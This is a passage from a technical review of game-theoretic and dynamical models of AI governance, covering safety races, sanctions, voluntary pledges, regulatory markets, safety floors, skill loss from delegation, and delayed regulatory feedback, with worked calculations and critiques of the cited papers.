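Social welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also examine disasters whose cost falls on all the participants in the race, and their short-race thresholds survive. Harm to people outside the race is another matter. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders D times what it costs the developer. Safety is then better for everyone together when

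p > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + D)

With s = 1.5 and D = 9, this threshold is 0.033 instead of 0.33. The developers bear none of the extra harm, so their behaviour doesn't change. The dilemma zone therefore starts at about 3% and covers nearly all of the old innovation zone.

The original measure is very permissive when the speed advantage, s, is large. With s = 4 the lower threshold is 0.75, so regulators should stay out of a race with a 70% chance of disaster. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use large language models as an illustration, with the risk centred on 50% and the speed advantage on 4. They conclude that regulation there would mainly be over-regulation, as long as the risk falls only on the companies.

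The innovation zone also depends on averaging payoffs per round, which amounts to assuming that a developer who finishes early can go on to the next prize. Supremacy in a field seems more like a prize that is won once. If it is, and nobody discounts the future, two unsafe developers each expect (1 − p)/2 of the prize, which is less than the 1/2 that two safe developers each expect whenever the risk p is above zero. The innovation zone then disappears, and the dilemma zone covers risks from 0 to 0.67 whatever the value of s. The warning about over-regulation is therefore much weaker than it appears in the three-zone diagram.

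In a long race, the prize is so distant that income per round decides the outcome, and monitoring matters more than speed. Han and colleagues let developers share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Safety costs 1 per round, and an unsafe developer earns nothing in a round when monitors detect it. If the disaster risk is 20% and monitors detect half of all unsafe work, safe development takes over and each developer earns 1 per round. At the same risk without monitoring, unsafe development takes over and each earns 1.6. Han and colleagues infer that less monitoring and more risk-taking are better in such cases, which again follows only if nobody outside the industry gets hurt. At high risk, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare.

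### Slowing down the unsafe

Losing one round's income hardly matters to a developer in a short race, because the prize is much larger. An effective sanction has to affect the chance of winning or the time it takes to win. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore models a sanction as a loss of speed. A third type of developer, the sanctioner, works safely and slows any rival it has seen skip safety work by s_β, but is itself slowed by s_α. Reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate could have such effects.

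Suppose that both slow down equally. The unsafe developer still wins, but later, and its payoff per round falls. A race then lasts r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds, and sanctioners have the advantage over unsafe developers if

p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

(The published formula has 2Wr in place of 2W/r, but the line before it gives the version here.) For W = 100 and s = 1.5:

| Speed that each side loses | Lowest p at which sanctioners have the advantage |
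|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 or more | 0.33 |

At the bottom of the table, the sanction completely stops both the sanctioner and the developer it punishes. This still eliminates the whole dilemma zone, because sanctioners do well against each other and unsafe developers no longer profit from meeting sanctioners. In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher.

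Sanctions that slow the target a lot and the sanctioner only a little bring the opposite problem. If a sanction slows the sanctioner by 0.3 and its target by 1, their speeds become 0.7 and 0.5, and the sanctioner wins the race after about 142 rounds. Sanctioners then have the advantage over unsafe developers at every level of risk, including zero. At p = 0.1 this is over-regulation by the model's measure, because developers in an industry of sanctioners earn 0.5 each, 26% less than the 0.675 they would earn if everyone skipped safety work.

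Even then, the industry may not stay safe. When every developer is safe, there is no one to punish, so developers who would never punish do exactly as well as those who would. The share of non-punishers can grow by chance until there are enough of them for unsafe developers to exploit, and the industry then cycles through the three strategies.

Rewards work differently. In the same paper, a rewarder speeds up safe competitors by s_β at a cost of s_α to its own speed, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Rewarders have the advantage over unsafe developers if

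p > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

Rewards therefore help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But two developers who reward each other then work at a speed of 2.5, faster than any unsafe developer, and few kinds of help could speed them up that much.

Rewarders also stay rare, since a safe developer who accepts help and gives none always does better. Rewarders displace unsafe developers, these free riders then displace the rewarders, and unsafe development can return. This weakness is useful at low risk, because it lets unsafe development prevail where developers benefit from it. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is known to be high. Their advice treats lost innovation as the main danger of a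 mistake. A regulator more worried about disasters could reasonably prefer sanctions when the risk is unknown.

### Binding pledges

A regulator who doesn't know p can't tell which zone the race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let the developers decide whether to commit to safety. Before each race, two developers can agree to work safely, and only a developer who signs and then breaks the agreement faces a sanction. A developer who refuses to sign can skip safety work without being sanctioned, but a rival who was willing to sign then skips it too.

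That last detail largely determines the outcome, as a comparison between developers who sign and keep pledges and developers who always refuse shows. Two signers get 1/2 each. In any race that involves a refuser, both developers work unsafely and get (1 − p)s/2 each. Signing therefore gives a higher payoff when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/s, which is also the condition for safety to be better for the developers as a group. The rule can therefore be written without knowing the risk p. Refusers take over at p = 0.1, and signers take over at p = 0.6.

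Developers can undermine an agreement by signing it and then cheating. Han and colleagues find that cheats survive when sanctions are burdensome to impose relative to their effect. The results are similar when an institution, rather than the other signer, imposes the sanction. They study only agreements between two developers. They leave larger groups to later work, noting that one refusal there might release everyone else from their pledges.

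The weakness is again that developers don't account for harm to outsiders. They will refuse to sign whenever p is below 1 − 1/s, even if the harm to the public from a disaster would be many times the value of the prize. Bova and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that voluntary agreements can supplement government targets but can't replace them.

### Paying private regulators

In the models above, sanctions come from competitors or from an institution that enforces perfectly. Bova and colleagues instead model a regulatory market, in which every AI company must hire a private regulator and the government pays these regulators. A high-quality regulator spends 1 unit on better tools and staff and detects unsafe work with a probability of 0.6, while a low-quality regulator spends nothing on these and detects no unsafe work. A company caught working unsafely must slow down to half the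 speed of a safe developer.

For s = 1.5, safety spreads without detection only when the risk is above 0.78. Detection at this rate lowers that threshold to about 0.35, close to the 0.33 above which the developers would want safety to spread. (This calculation restores a factor s missing from one entry in the printed payoff table.) A higher detection rate would deter unsafe work even in the innovation zone.

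The companies observe which regulators are good, and many learn to work safely only under a good one. The government can pay in two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. What Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive pays every regulator in advance, and the government takes the money back if an unsafe company slipped through. With a payment of 1.2, the regulators' profits are:

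| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always work unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a good regulator deters the unsafe work it would be paid to catch, so it makes a loss and gives up, and unsafe work resumes. A larger bounty doesn't solve this because there is still nothing to catch in the last row. Under the vigilant incentive, good regulators are better off in that row as long as the payment exceeds their extra cost of 1.

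A weakness remains in the first row, because a regulator earns more by doing nothing once companies are safe out of habit, and this complacency can let unsafe work return. In the middle row, regulators who can't deter anyone stop investing. Bova and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because deterrence tends to fail where the risk is low and the speed advantage high, which is where they don't want enforcement. They compare the market with a government agency that always enforces at the same detection rate. The agency removes the dilemma zone completely, while the market leaves some unsafe work in it, but the agency over-regulates far more outside the zone.

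If disasters harm the public, and that harm reaches about 20% of society's benefit from getting AI sooner, over-regulation is no longer an important concern in the model, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. The scheme assumes that the government eventually finds out which unsafe companies the regulators missed, but a government that can do this already has much of the expertise it was hoping to buy.

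### A floor that lowers safety

Sanctions act on developers who compete, but many AI products pass through two firms in turn. One firm builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a minimum safety standard, or floor, in this setting. The game is static, with each firm moving once, so it has no basins of attraction, and the analysis covers only how the outcome changes with the rule.

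In the simplest version, the general developer brings the product to a safety level x at a cost of x². The specialist raises it to y at a further cost of (y − x)². Customers value safety, so revenue equals y. If the firms split it equally, the general developer's payoff is y/2 − x², and the specialist's is y/2 − (y − x)².

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until one more unit costs as much as the firm's half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

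A minimum standard can reduce safety even when the product already exceeds it. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, when the product would otherwise reach 0.5. The general developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the general developer does no safety work. In that case the specialist pays 0.16 and receives 0.2, so it keeps 0.04 and stays in business. The general developer receives 0.2 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

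The next table gives the outcomes for several floors, keeping the equal split.

| Floor on general developer | Floor on specialist | Safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

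A floor of 0.3 has no effect, because half of 0.3 is too little to tempt the general developer to stop. Once the floor passes 0.375, the developer is tempted, and safety drops suddenly from 0.5 to 0.375. Safety then rises with the floor and returns to 0.5 when the floor reaches 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version, for any fixed split that gives both firms a share, some floor just below the unregulated level always lowers safety.

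Negotiation weakens this result. If the firms know the floor before they choose the revenue split that maximizes their joint payoff, only floors between about 0.44 and 0.5 backfire. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a floor of 0.49 leads the firms to give the general developer about 88% of the revenue. Safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the specialist makes no profit.

In the last row of the table, both firms earn more than they would without a rule, and safety doubles. They could not reach this outcome through an informal agreement. Once the general developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would rather stop at 0.75 than go on to 1. Expecting this, the general developer would invest less than 0.5. The two floors make the agreement binding, which may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A floor of 1 on the specialist alone produces the same safety but gives all the gains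 to the general developer.

A minimum safety standard can also be too high. Above a safety level of 2, revenue can't cover the cost no matter how the firms divide the work, so nobody makes the product. A level of 1 maximizes the firms' joint payoff, so any higher level is excessive by that measure. Someone who cares only about safety would set the standard at 2.

Laufer and colleagues find the same pattern when firms also invest in performance. They solved 49,686 games with different safety floors and splits. Floors backfired when they were just below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to the specialist. Floors that constrained both firms about equally could benefit both.

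Minimum standards backfire only when they displace safety work that firms would otherwise do voluntarily. In markets where customers don't notice or don't pay for safety, even a weak standard is an improvement.

### Races between a few strategic firms

Imitation is a doubtful description of how a few very large laboratories behave. Bova and colleagues concede that such companies may look further ahead and copy less, but they think assuming imitation still gives a useful first approximation. Other recent models assume instead that each competitor works out what the others will do.

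In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher chance of doom. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI.

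An example invented for illustration shows how firms can end up there. Each of n identical firms devotes a share x of its resources to speed and the rest to safety. A firm's chance of building AGI first is its share of all the resources devoted to speed, and the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe is its own x. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1. If there is one, every firm loses 1. No firm can gain by changing its own x when every firm chooses x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

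| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

With four firms, each expects to lose 0.09, but none wants to leave because quitting would raise its expected loss to 0.25. A firm that quits can no longer win but still suffers if one of the other three causes a catastrophe.

A shared catastrophe deters racing less than its size suggests. A firm that speeds up becomes more likely to cause the catastrophe itself, but its rivals become less likely to cause it. If all the firms are equally careless, these effects cancel. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this cancellation. In its model, the fear that a rival will move first outweighs the value of waiting, even though under standard investment theory a firm should wait when a mistake would be costly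 and irreversible.

The cancellation is only partial in the small example, because the shared loss still gives each firm a reason to take care with its own system. With five firms, doubling the shared loss lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 21%. Charging an extra 1 to whichever firm causes the catastrophe, with the shared loss unchanged, lowers it from 29% to 17%. Liability works better because its effect doesn't cancel, but it couldn't be enforced after an extinction.

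Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list policies that can help in some circumstances, including mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and the entry of a cautious public developer. Limits on resources are the trickiest, because more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk once it arrives reverses at the critical number of firms. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing.

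States cannot merge. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing may not serve even a selfish country, because it raises several kinds of risk and makes the opponent more likely to race. The paper disputes the description, common among advocates of racing, of this contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does.

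With the payoffs used by Han and colleagues, whether inspections need to be backed by sanctions depends on the risk, p. When s = 1.5, two developers face a prisoner's dilemma if p is between 0.33 and 0.67. Above 0.67, each does best to match the other, so a developer confident that its rival is working safely has no reason to cut corners. Inspections that provide this confidence could then be enough without sanctions. At p = 0.6, however, a developer who learned that its rival was working safely would cut corners.

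## Limits on reliance, and tipping points

Rules for developers don't determine how much people use the finished systems. If people lose skills they no longer practise, a regulator may want to limit reliance, for example by requiring pilots to fly some routes by hand. In several models from 2026, skill loss can pass a tipping point, after which skill doesn't return by itself. A limit works in these models by keeping some parameter on the safe side of that point, and whether it succeeds can depend on when it starts.

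### Handing over a fixed share

Wu and colleagues track human cognition H, data quality Q and model capability M. People hand a share u of their thinking to AI:

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

The letters a to f are positive constants. People gain ability from the thinking they still do and lose it as they hand more of their thinking to AI. Human thought improves the shared stock of data, while AI-generated content, A, degrades it. Models improve with good data and get worse with synthetic training data, S. In the simulations, A is proportional to uM, and S is proportional to A. The three r terms represent outside help: education, data curation and better model design.

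Wu and colleagues report that the healthy equilibrium loses stability when u passes a critical value, but their printed equations don't produce this loss of stability. With u fixed, the equations are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable for every u above zero. Human cognition settles at [a(1 − u) + r_H]/(bu). With a = b = 1 and no education, this level falls smoothly from 4 at u = 0.2 to 1 at u = 0.5 and 0.25 at u = 0.8. Wu and colleagues place the critical value where the equilibrium level of Q falls most steeply, but in these equations the fall is always steepest at the lowest u considered.

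This model therefore has no point of no return, so lowering u restores cognition however late it happens. Wu and colleagues don't model a rule, but governance can be read into u, which a regulator might hold down, and into the r terms, which it might raise.

### When reliance responds to skill

A tipping point can appear if people delegate more as their own skill falls behind the machine's. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability H and the share of tasks delegated to AI, D. With their baseline values, the equations are:

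dH/dt = 0.05(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − 0.03HD

dD/dt = 0.5D(1 − D)(K − H + D)

People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. They forget in proportion to D. Delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own. The extra D in the last bracket represents social pressure from others who delegate.

Full capability (H = 1) with no delegation (D = 0) is a stable equilibrium whenever K is below 1, and zero capability with full delegation is stable at every K. When K = 0.9, delegation falls only if H exceeds 0.9 + D. A society that starts with H = 0.95 and D = 0.02 meets this condition, so its delegation falls to zero and its capability rises to 1. A society that starts with H = 0.8 and D = 0.1 would need a capability above 1, which is impossible, so its delegation grows until it is total and its capability falls to zero.

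Park and colleagues nevertheless report a threshold at K ≈ 0.85, where average capability falls most steeply in their simulations. The simulations follow 100 people who start near H = 0.8 and D = 0.1, with some randomness and occasional AI failures. After 200 steps, average capability is above 0.8 if K is below 0.8, but it is 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.9. The equations' tipping point is at K = 1, where the healthy equilibrium stops being stable. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to random fluctuations that push people across the boundary, but the example at K = 0.9 has no randomness and still collapses. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on where the simulated people start.

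Unlike Wu and colleagues' paper, this one models a rule that people must do a fixed fraction of tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, capability falls from 0.8 to 0.16 without the rule, to 0.31 if the fraction is 20%, and to 0.53 if it is 40%. The paper describes the 20% rule as preserving 92% more capability, which is correct relative to 0.16, but people still lose more than half of their initial capability.

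A regulator could also try to limit K. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model of this kind, in which welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a threshold and then falls, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the benefit of better recommendations. A regulator might then keep AI less accurate than it could be.

### What the PISA scores can test

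Park and colleagues also fit their capability equation to 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The scores come from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and each country's internet adoption is used to represent D. With three parameters shared across countries, the equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. Models with separate trends for each country fit slightly better but need up to 30 parameters, and the equation does better on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters.

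The fit is less impressive than it sounds. Countries with similar internet adoption have very different scores, so each curve presumably starts from its own country's first score, which would by itself account for most of the variation. Internet adoption is a poor measure of how much mathematics students delegate, and the pandemic and curriculum changes also affected scores. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish causation.

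More importantly, the fit doesn't test the tipping point. It uses only the first equation, with D supplied from outside, and for any fixed D that equation has a single stable equilibrium. The two long-run states appear only when delegation responds to capability, and the PISA data don't cover that response. The fitted values also extrapolate badly. They imply that if a country's internet adoption stayed at 97%, roughly Sweden's level in 2022, its students would eventually lose almost all their mathematical skill. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the model, and say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the two stable states.

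### An equilibrium that vanishes

In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, the healthy state can disappear altogether. X is the ability to reason about new problems and Y is accumulated knowledge, both on a scale like that of IQ. Without AI they settle at about 88 and 105. In the case with the tipping point:

dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161(1 − 1.5h)X

Reasoning builds knowledge, which in turn supports reasoning. AI weakens the effect of reasoning on knowledge through h, which rises from 0 towards 1 as machine capability grows relative to a combined human score. Machine capability is K₀ + 0.22X + 0.31Y, where K₀ is the part that doesn't depend on people.

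As K₀ rises, reasoning contributes less to knowledge, so knowledge falls and reasoning falls with it. Machine capability also falls, but the human score falls faster, so the ratio of machine capability to the human score rises and further weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge. At K₀ = 11.98 the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both disappear, the same saddle-node pattern as in the overharvested fish pond. Total machine capability at that point is about 33, compared with 52 in the calibration to published test scores, so 11.98 isn't a level of machine capability that an inspector could look for.

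When K₀ is between 8.84 and 11.98, the outcome depends on the starting point. At K₀ = 11.48, for instance, the stable equilibrium is at X = 57 and Y = 44, and the unstable equilibrium on the boundary is at X = 45 and Y = 21.

These results require AI to strongly weaken the link between reasoning and knowledge. At the coefficient of 1.5, AI at full strength would reverse the link, so that reasoning reduced knowledge. If the coefficient is 1, there is no tipping point within the range examined, and the smallest value that produces one is 1.234. That minimum depends on how much knowledge people would keep without reasoning. In the calibration, 13% of the upkeep of knowledge comes from sources other than reasoning. If the share were 30%, the coefficient would have to reach 1.866, and the collapse at 11.98 would not happen. The ageing data used in the calibration can't determine this share.

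The tipping point also lies at Y = 33, below the range of 40 to 140 that Jolakoski and colleagues treat as interpretable in one of their searches. People would suffer a catastrophic loss of knowledge long before reaching that point, which is a reason for limits whether or not a tipping point follows.

Jolakoski and colleagues don't model a regulatory rule, but a regulator could treat K₀ as something to cap, or try to keep AI from weakening the link between reasoning and knowledge. They favour preserving that link but leave open which ways of deploying AI would do so. Recovery from small disturbances slows near the tipping point, but this isn't a practical warning sign because recovery already takes about 28 years when K₀ is 2 below that point.

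### Early and late limits

Where two long-run states coexist, the same limit can succeed early and fail late. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove that a boundary separates the two outcomes in a model of a learner with skill θ who delegates a share p of tasks:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − 2pθ]

dp/dt = 3p(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − 0.25]

The learner gains skill through practice and loses it through delegation. The learner delegates more when the AI, whose skill is 0.5 here, performs better than the learner.

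Suppose a school makes a learner cut delegation to 0.2 and then lets the learner choose freely again. If skill is 0.5 at the time of the cut, practice lifts it above the AI's level. Delegation then falls and the learner reaches full skill. If skill has already dropped to 0.2, it recovers only to about 0.29, which is still below the AI's level, so delegation rises again and skill declines towards zero.

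A later cut has to be deeper. The table, calculated from these equations, gives the level below which delegation must fall.

| Skill at the time of the cut | Cut delegation to below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 |

If the school instead caps delegation at 0.2 permanently, even a learner with very little skill eventually passes the AI's level and no longer needs the cap. Any permanent cap below 1/3 has this effect. The required cap falls to 0.11 when the AI's skill is 0.8 and to 0.05 when it is 0.9. This matches Huang and Vishnoi's general result that better AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to low skill.

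Under the equations of Park and colleagues, a late rescue is also possible but slow. Park and colleagues describe recovery as practically infeasible. In one place they estimate that capability would take about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to 0.5 with all AI removed, but their equation gives about 92 and their sensitivity analysis gives 78. With K = 0.9, however, a temporary ban has to last until capability reaches about 0.8 if people then return to AI for 2% of their tasks. That takes about 27 time units from a capability of 0.5 and about 120 from zero.

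Even a permanent limit can come too late if it makes AI less attractive without restricting its use. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, let people choose between working alone and working with AI, and copy those who do better. Working alone pays in proportion to skill. AI pays a basic benefit B, minus a cost that grows with the share of users, x, because their work becomes less original. With the paper's values, and once average skill has adjusted to x, AI has an advantage of

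B − 1 + 0.75x

Suppose a tax holds B at 0.6. If 20% of people use AI, the advantage of using it is −0.25 and use declines. If 80% use it, the advantage is +0.20 and use spreads, because the others have lost so much skill that working alone yields little. When Frigerio and colleagues add occasional random switches, use jumps once B passes 0.925 and doesn't fall back until B drops below 0.325. The tax would therefore prevent the jump but couldn't reverse it. The tax is an interpretation of B, since the published model includes no regulatory rule.

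A rule that made AI output more varied could make reversal even harder. It would weaken the main deterrent to AI use once most people have adopted it, which is that users sound like everyone else.

### Do the equations create the threshold?

These tipping points may depend on the chosen formulas. For example, a small change to the capability equation of Park and colleagues can remove the threshold. Suppose people delegate a share 0.9(1 − H) of their tasks, where H is their capability. The original learning term includes the factor H + 0.01, which makes learning depend on existing skill. With this factor, anyone who starts above a capability of about 0.48 recovers fully, and anyone who starts below it ends near zero. Without it, beginners can learn as readily as anyone else, and everyone recovers fully.

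Park and colleagues answer the objection only in part. They vary their parameters but not their formulas, and find that the threshold stays between about 0.82 and 0.92. They also call the threshold a feature of any system that combines this kind of learning with forgetting through disuse, but their own PISA equation combines the two and has no threshold when delegation is fixed. Wu and colleagues offer no robustness test, and Jolakoski and colleagues say their thresholds depend on the functional form as well as the parameter ranges.

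Huang and Vishnoi also report the same two outcomes with other formulas for performance and forgetting, noisy or biased delegation choices, several skills, and people who learn something from the AI while delegating. These variations all keep the feedback between skill and delegation. When Huang and Vishnoi hold delegation fixed, only one long-run outcome remains, so the feedback is the assumption that most needs evidence.

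Frigerio and colleagues show that, even with the feedback in place, the range from 0.325 to 0.925 depends on a simplifying assumption that people who work alone have only average skill. These people keep practising, so they should be better than average, and working alone should stay attractive for longer. When the model tracks each person's skill, and skills adapt about as fast as people change their way of working, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. The tax that holds B at 0.6 then works even after nearly everyone has adopted AI. If skills adapt faster still, the range disappears, although the population can split into highly skilled people and people who depend on AI.

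## Regulation that responds to events, with delay

In the models of skill and reliance, the modeller chooses when a limit starts and how strict it is. Real regulators often tighten the rules only after something goes wrong. A modeller can represent this by giving governance its own equation, so that its strength changes with events, as in Chakraborty's simulation. The time regulators take to respond can then determine the outcome.

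### From harm to grievance to rules

A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which add to or subtract from them. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes one they built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In the model's main loop, more capable AI causes present harm and raises the risk of losing control of it later. Both increase public grievance, which leads to regulation, and regulation slows the growth of capability.

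Other loops counteract this one. More capable AI speeds up further progress by providing better research tools and attracting investment. It also makes the economy dependent on AI, and the companies that profit pay for lobbying, which weakens the link between grievance and regulation. Voluntary commitments can also weaken that link by making binding rules seem unnecessary, while activists strengthen it. Safety research benefits from better AI but may not keep up with it.

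Each step from harm to regulation takes time and weakens the eventual response. People may never hear about an incident, or may be angry about it without any politician acting. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore think that a modest transparency law could matter a great deal if it helps governments respond faster. They think it is even more important that the response is strengthened at some step, because the public reacts strongly or politicians do more than voters demand.

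These conclusions come from the structure of the model, not from data. Capability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full artificial general intelligence, and an average "incident rate" replaces the sudden scandals that provoke the public. When the model produced an implausible outcome, the team reconsidered the logic behind it. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but it makes a plausible outcome weak evidence that the model is right. The team argues that having to choose precise numbers exposes hidden assumptions, but it has postponed a systematic test of how much the results depend on those numbers.

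### Capacity and limiter

The same post describes a much smaller model with two stocks, a self-reinforcing capacity and a limiter that restrains it. The result depends on how the rate at which the gap between them adds to the limiter compares with the rate at which capacity accelerates. Capacity grows exponentially if the limiter's rate is lower, grows linearly if the rates are equal, and levels off if the limiter's rate is higher. The starting values affect only the timing and the final level.

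The following equations are a reconstruction that reproduces these results. C is capacity, L is the limiter, and r and k are the two rates:

dC/dt = r(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap, G = C − L, changes at the rate (r − k)G. The gap shrinks only if k is greater than r.

Suppose r = 0.5 and k = 1 per year, and capacity starts at 1 and the limiter at 0. At first, capacity grows by 0.5 a year and the limiter by 1 a year. The gap between them halves about every 1.4 years, and capacity levels off at 2, where the limiter catches up.

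Capacity can settle at any level in these equations, because every state in which C equals L is an equilibrium. Starting the limiter late therefore raises the level at which capacity settles. If the limiter stays at zero for two years, capacity grows to 2.7 in that time and eventually levels off at 5.4.

### When the limiter reacts late

The small model can also show what happens if regulators respond to old information. The calculations in this part are an addition to the published model. Suppose that the limiter reacts to the gap as it was T years earlier, and doesn't react at all for the first T years. The gap then follows

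dG/dt = rG(t) − kG(t − T)

With r = 0.5, k = 1 and a one-year delay, capacity overshoots its final level of 2. It reaches 2.6 after about 2.9 years because the limiter is still responding to the smaller gap of a year earlier. The limiter then keeps rising after it has caught up, and capacity falls to 1.6 in year 6. The swings get smaller, and capacity settles at the same level as it would without a delay.

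With a delay of 1.5 years, the swings get larger. Capacity climbs to 3.8, and the restraint that follows brings it down to zero shortly before year 7. The equations would then give a negative capacity, which has no meaning.

The threshold between these two cases is the delay at which the gap swings forever without growing or shrinking. Such a swing has the form cos(ωt), where ω sets its speed. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions, k cos(ωT) = r and k sin(ωT) = ω. Together they give ω = √(k² − r²) and

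T = arccos(r/k) / √(k² − r²)

For r = 0.5 and k = 1, this is 1.21 years. The table gives the threshold for other strengths of response.

| Response, k | Where capacity levels off | Delay must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never, grows exponentially | No delay works |
| 0.5 | Never, grows by 0.5 a year | No delay works |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.77 years |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.50 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1.21 years |
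| 2 | 1.33 | 0.68 years |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.36 years |

A stronger response holds capacity lower, but a shorter delay is then enough to make the system unstable. This complicates the advice to amplify the signal. If regulators respond a year late, a system that settles when k is 1 swings ever more widely when k is 2. Speeding up the response does not have this drawback.

Weakening the response by lowering k towards r raises the threshold towards 1/r, which is two years here, but the threshold never reaches that limit. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves for the same equation that no response proportional to the delayed gap can stabilise the system once the delay reaches 1/r. An unrestrained gap doubles every 0.69/r years, so the limit is about 1.44 doubling times. If the gap doubled every six months,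 as compute does in Gan's models, the limit would be less than nine months.

Regulators can avoid this limit by responding to a forecast. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller that estimates the present state, predicts the state when its action will take effect, and responds to that prediction. In the example, a regulator with a two-year delay and perfect foresight could time its first measures to take effect just as the gap reached its predicted size. Capacity would then level off at 5.4 without swings. But a two-year forecast that used r = 0.6 instead of 0.5 would overestimate the unrestrained gap by 22%, so the method depends on knowing how fast the technology would grow.

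In practice some responses come quickly and others slowly. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (Bernard, 2009) proves that if this kind of equation is stable with a single delay, it is also stable with a spread of delays that has the same average. With k = 1, for instance, the gap still settles if half the response is immediate and half comes after two years, because the average delay is one year.

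The swings also depend on two assumptions in the reconstructed equations: capacity shrinks when the limiter exceeds it, and the limiter then relaxes. The published results don't test these assumptions, because neither happens in the version without delay, where the limiter only catches up with capacity. If developers instead never lose capacity and regulators never relax a rule, capacity stops growing permanently the first time the limiter reaches it. It stops at 2.6 with a one-year delay, at 3.8 with a delay of 1.5 years and at 9.6 with a delay of 2.5 years. That version has no swings and no two-year limit, but a late response still allows much more AI development than a prompt one.

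### Developers who watch the regulator

Unlimited swings are an artefact of equations without a floor or a ceiling. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a delayed regulator in a model that has both. The model concerns institutions in general, from content moderators to financial supervisors, but its equation resembles the one for developers who copy what pays. Let x be the share of agents who break the rules. With the values in Itkin's main example:

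dx/dt = x(1 − x)[2 − 7p(x(t − T))]

An agent gains 2 by breaking the rules and loses 7 if punished. The chance of punishment, p, depends on the share of agents that broke the rules T units of time ago, and it rises from near 0 to near 1 as that share passes 72%. The system is at rest when the expected punishment, 7p, equals the gain, which happens when p = 2/7 and 63% of agents break the rules.

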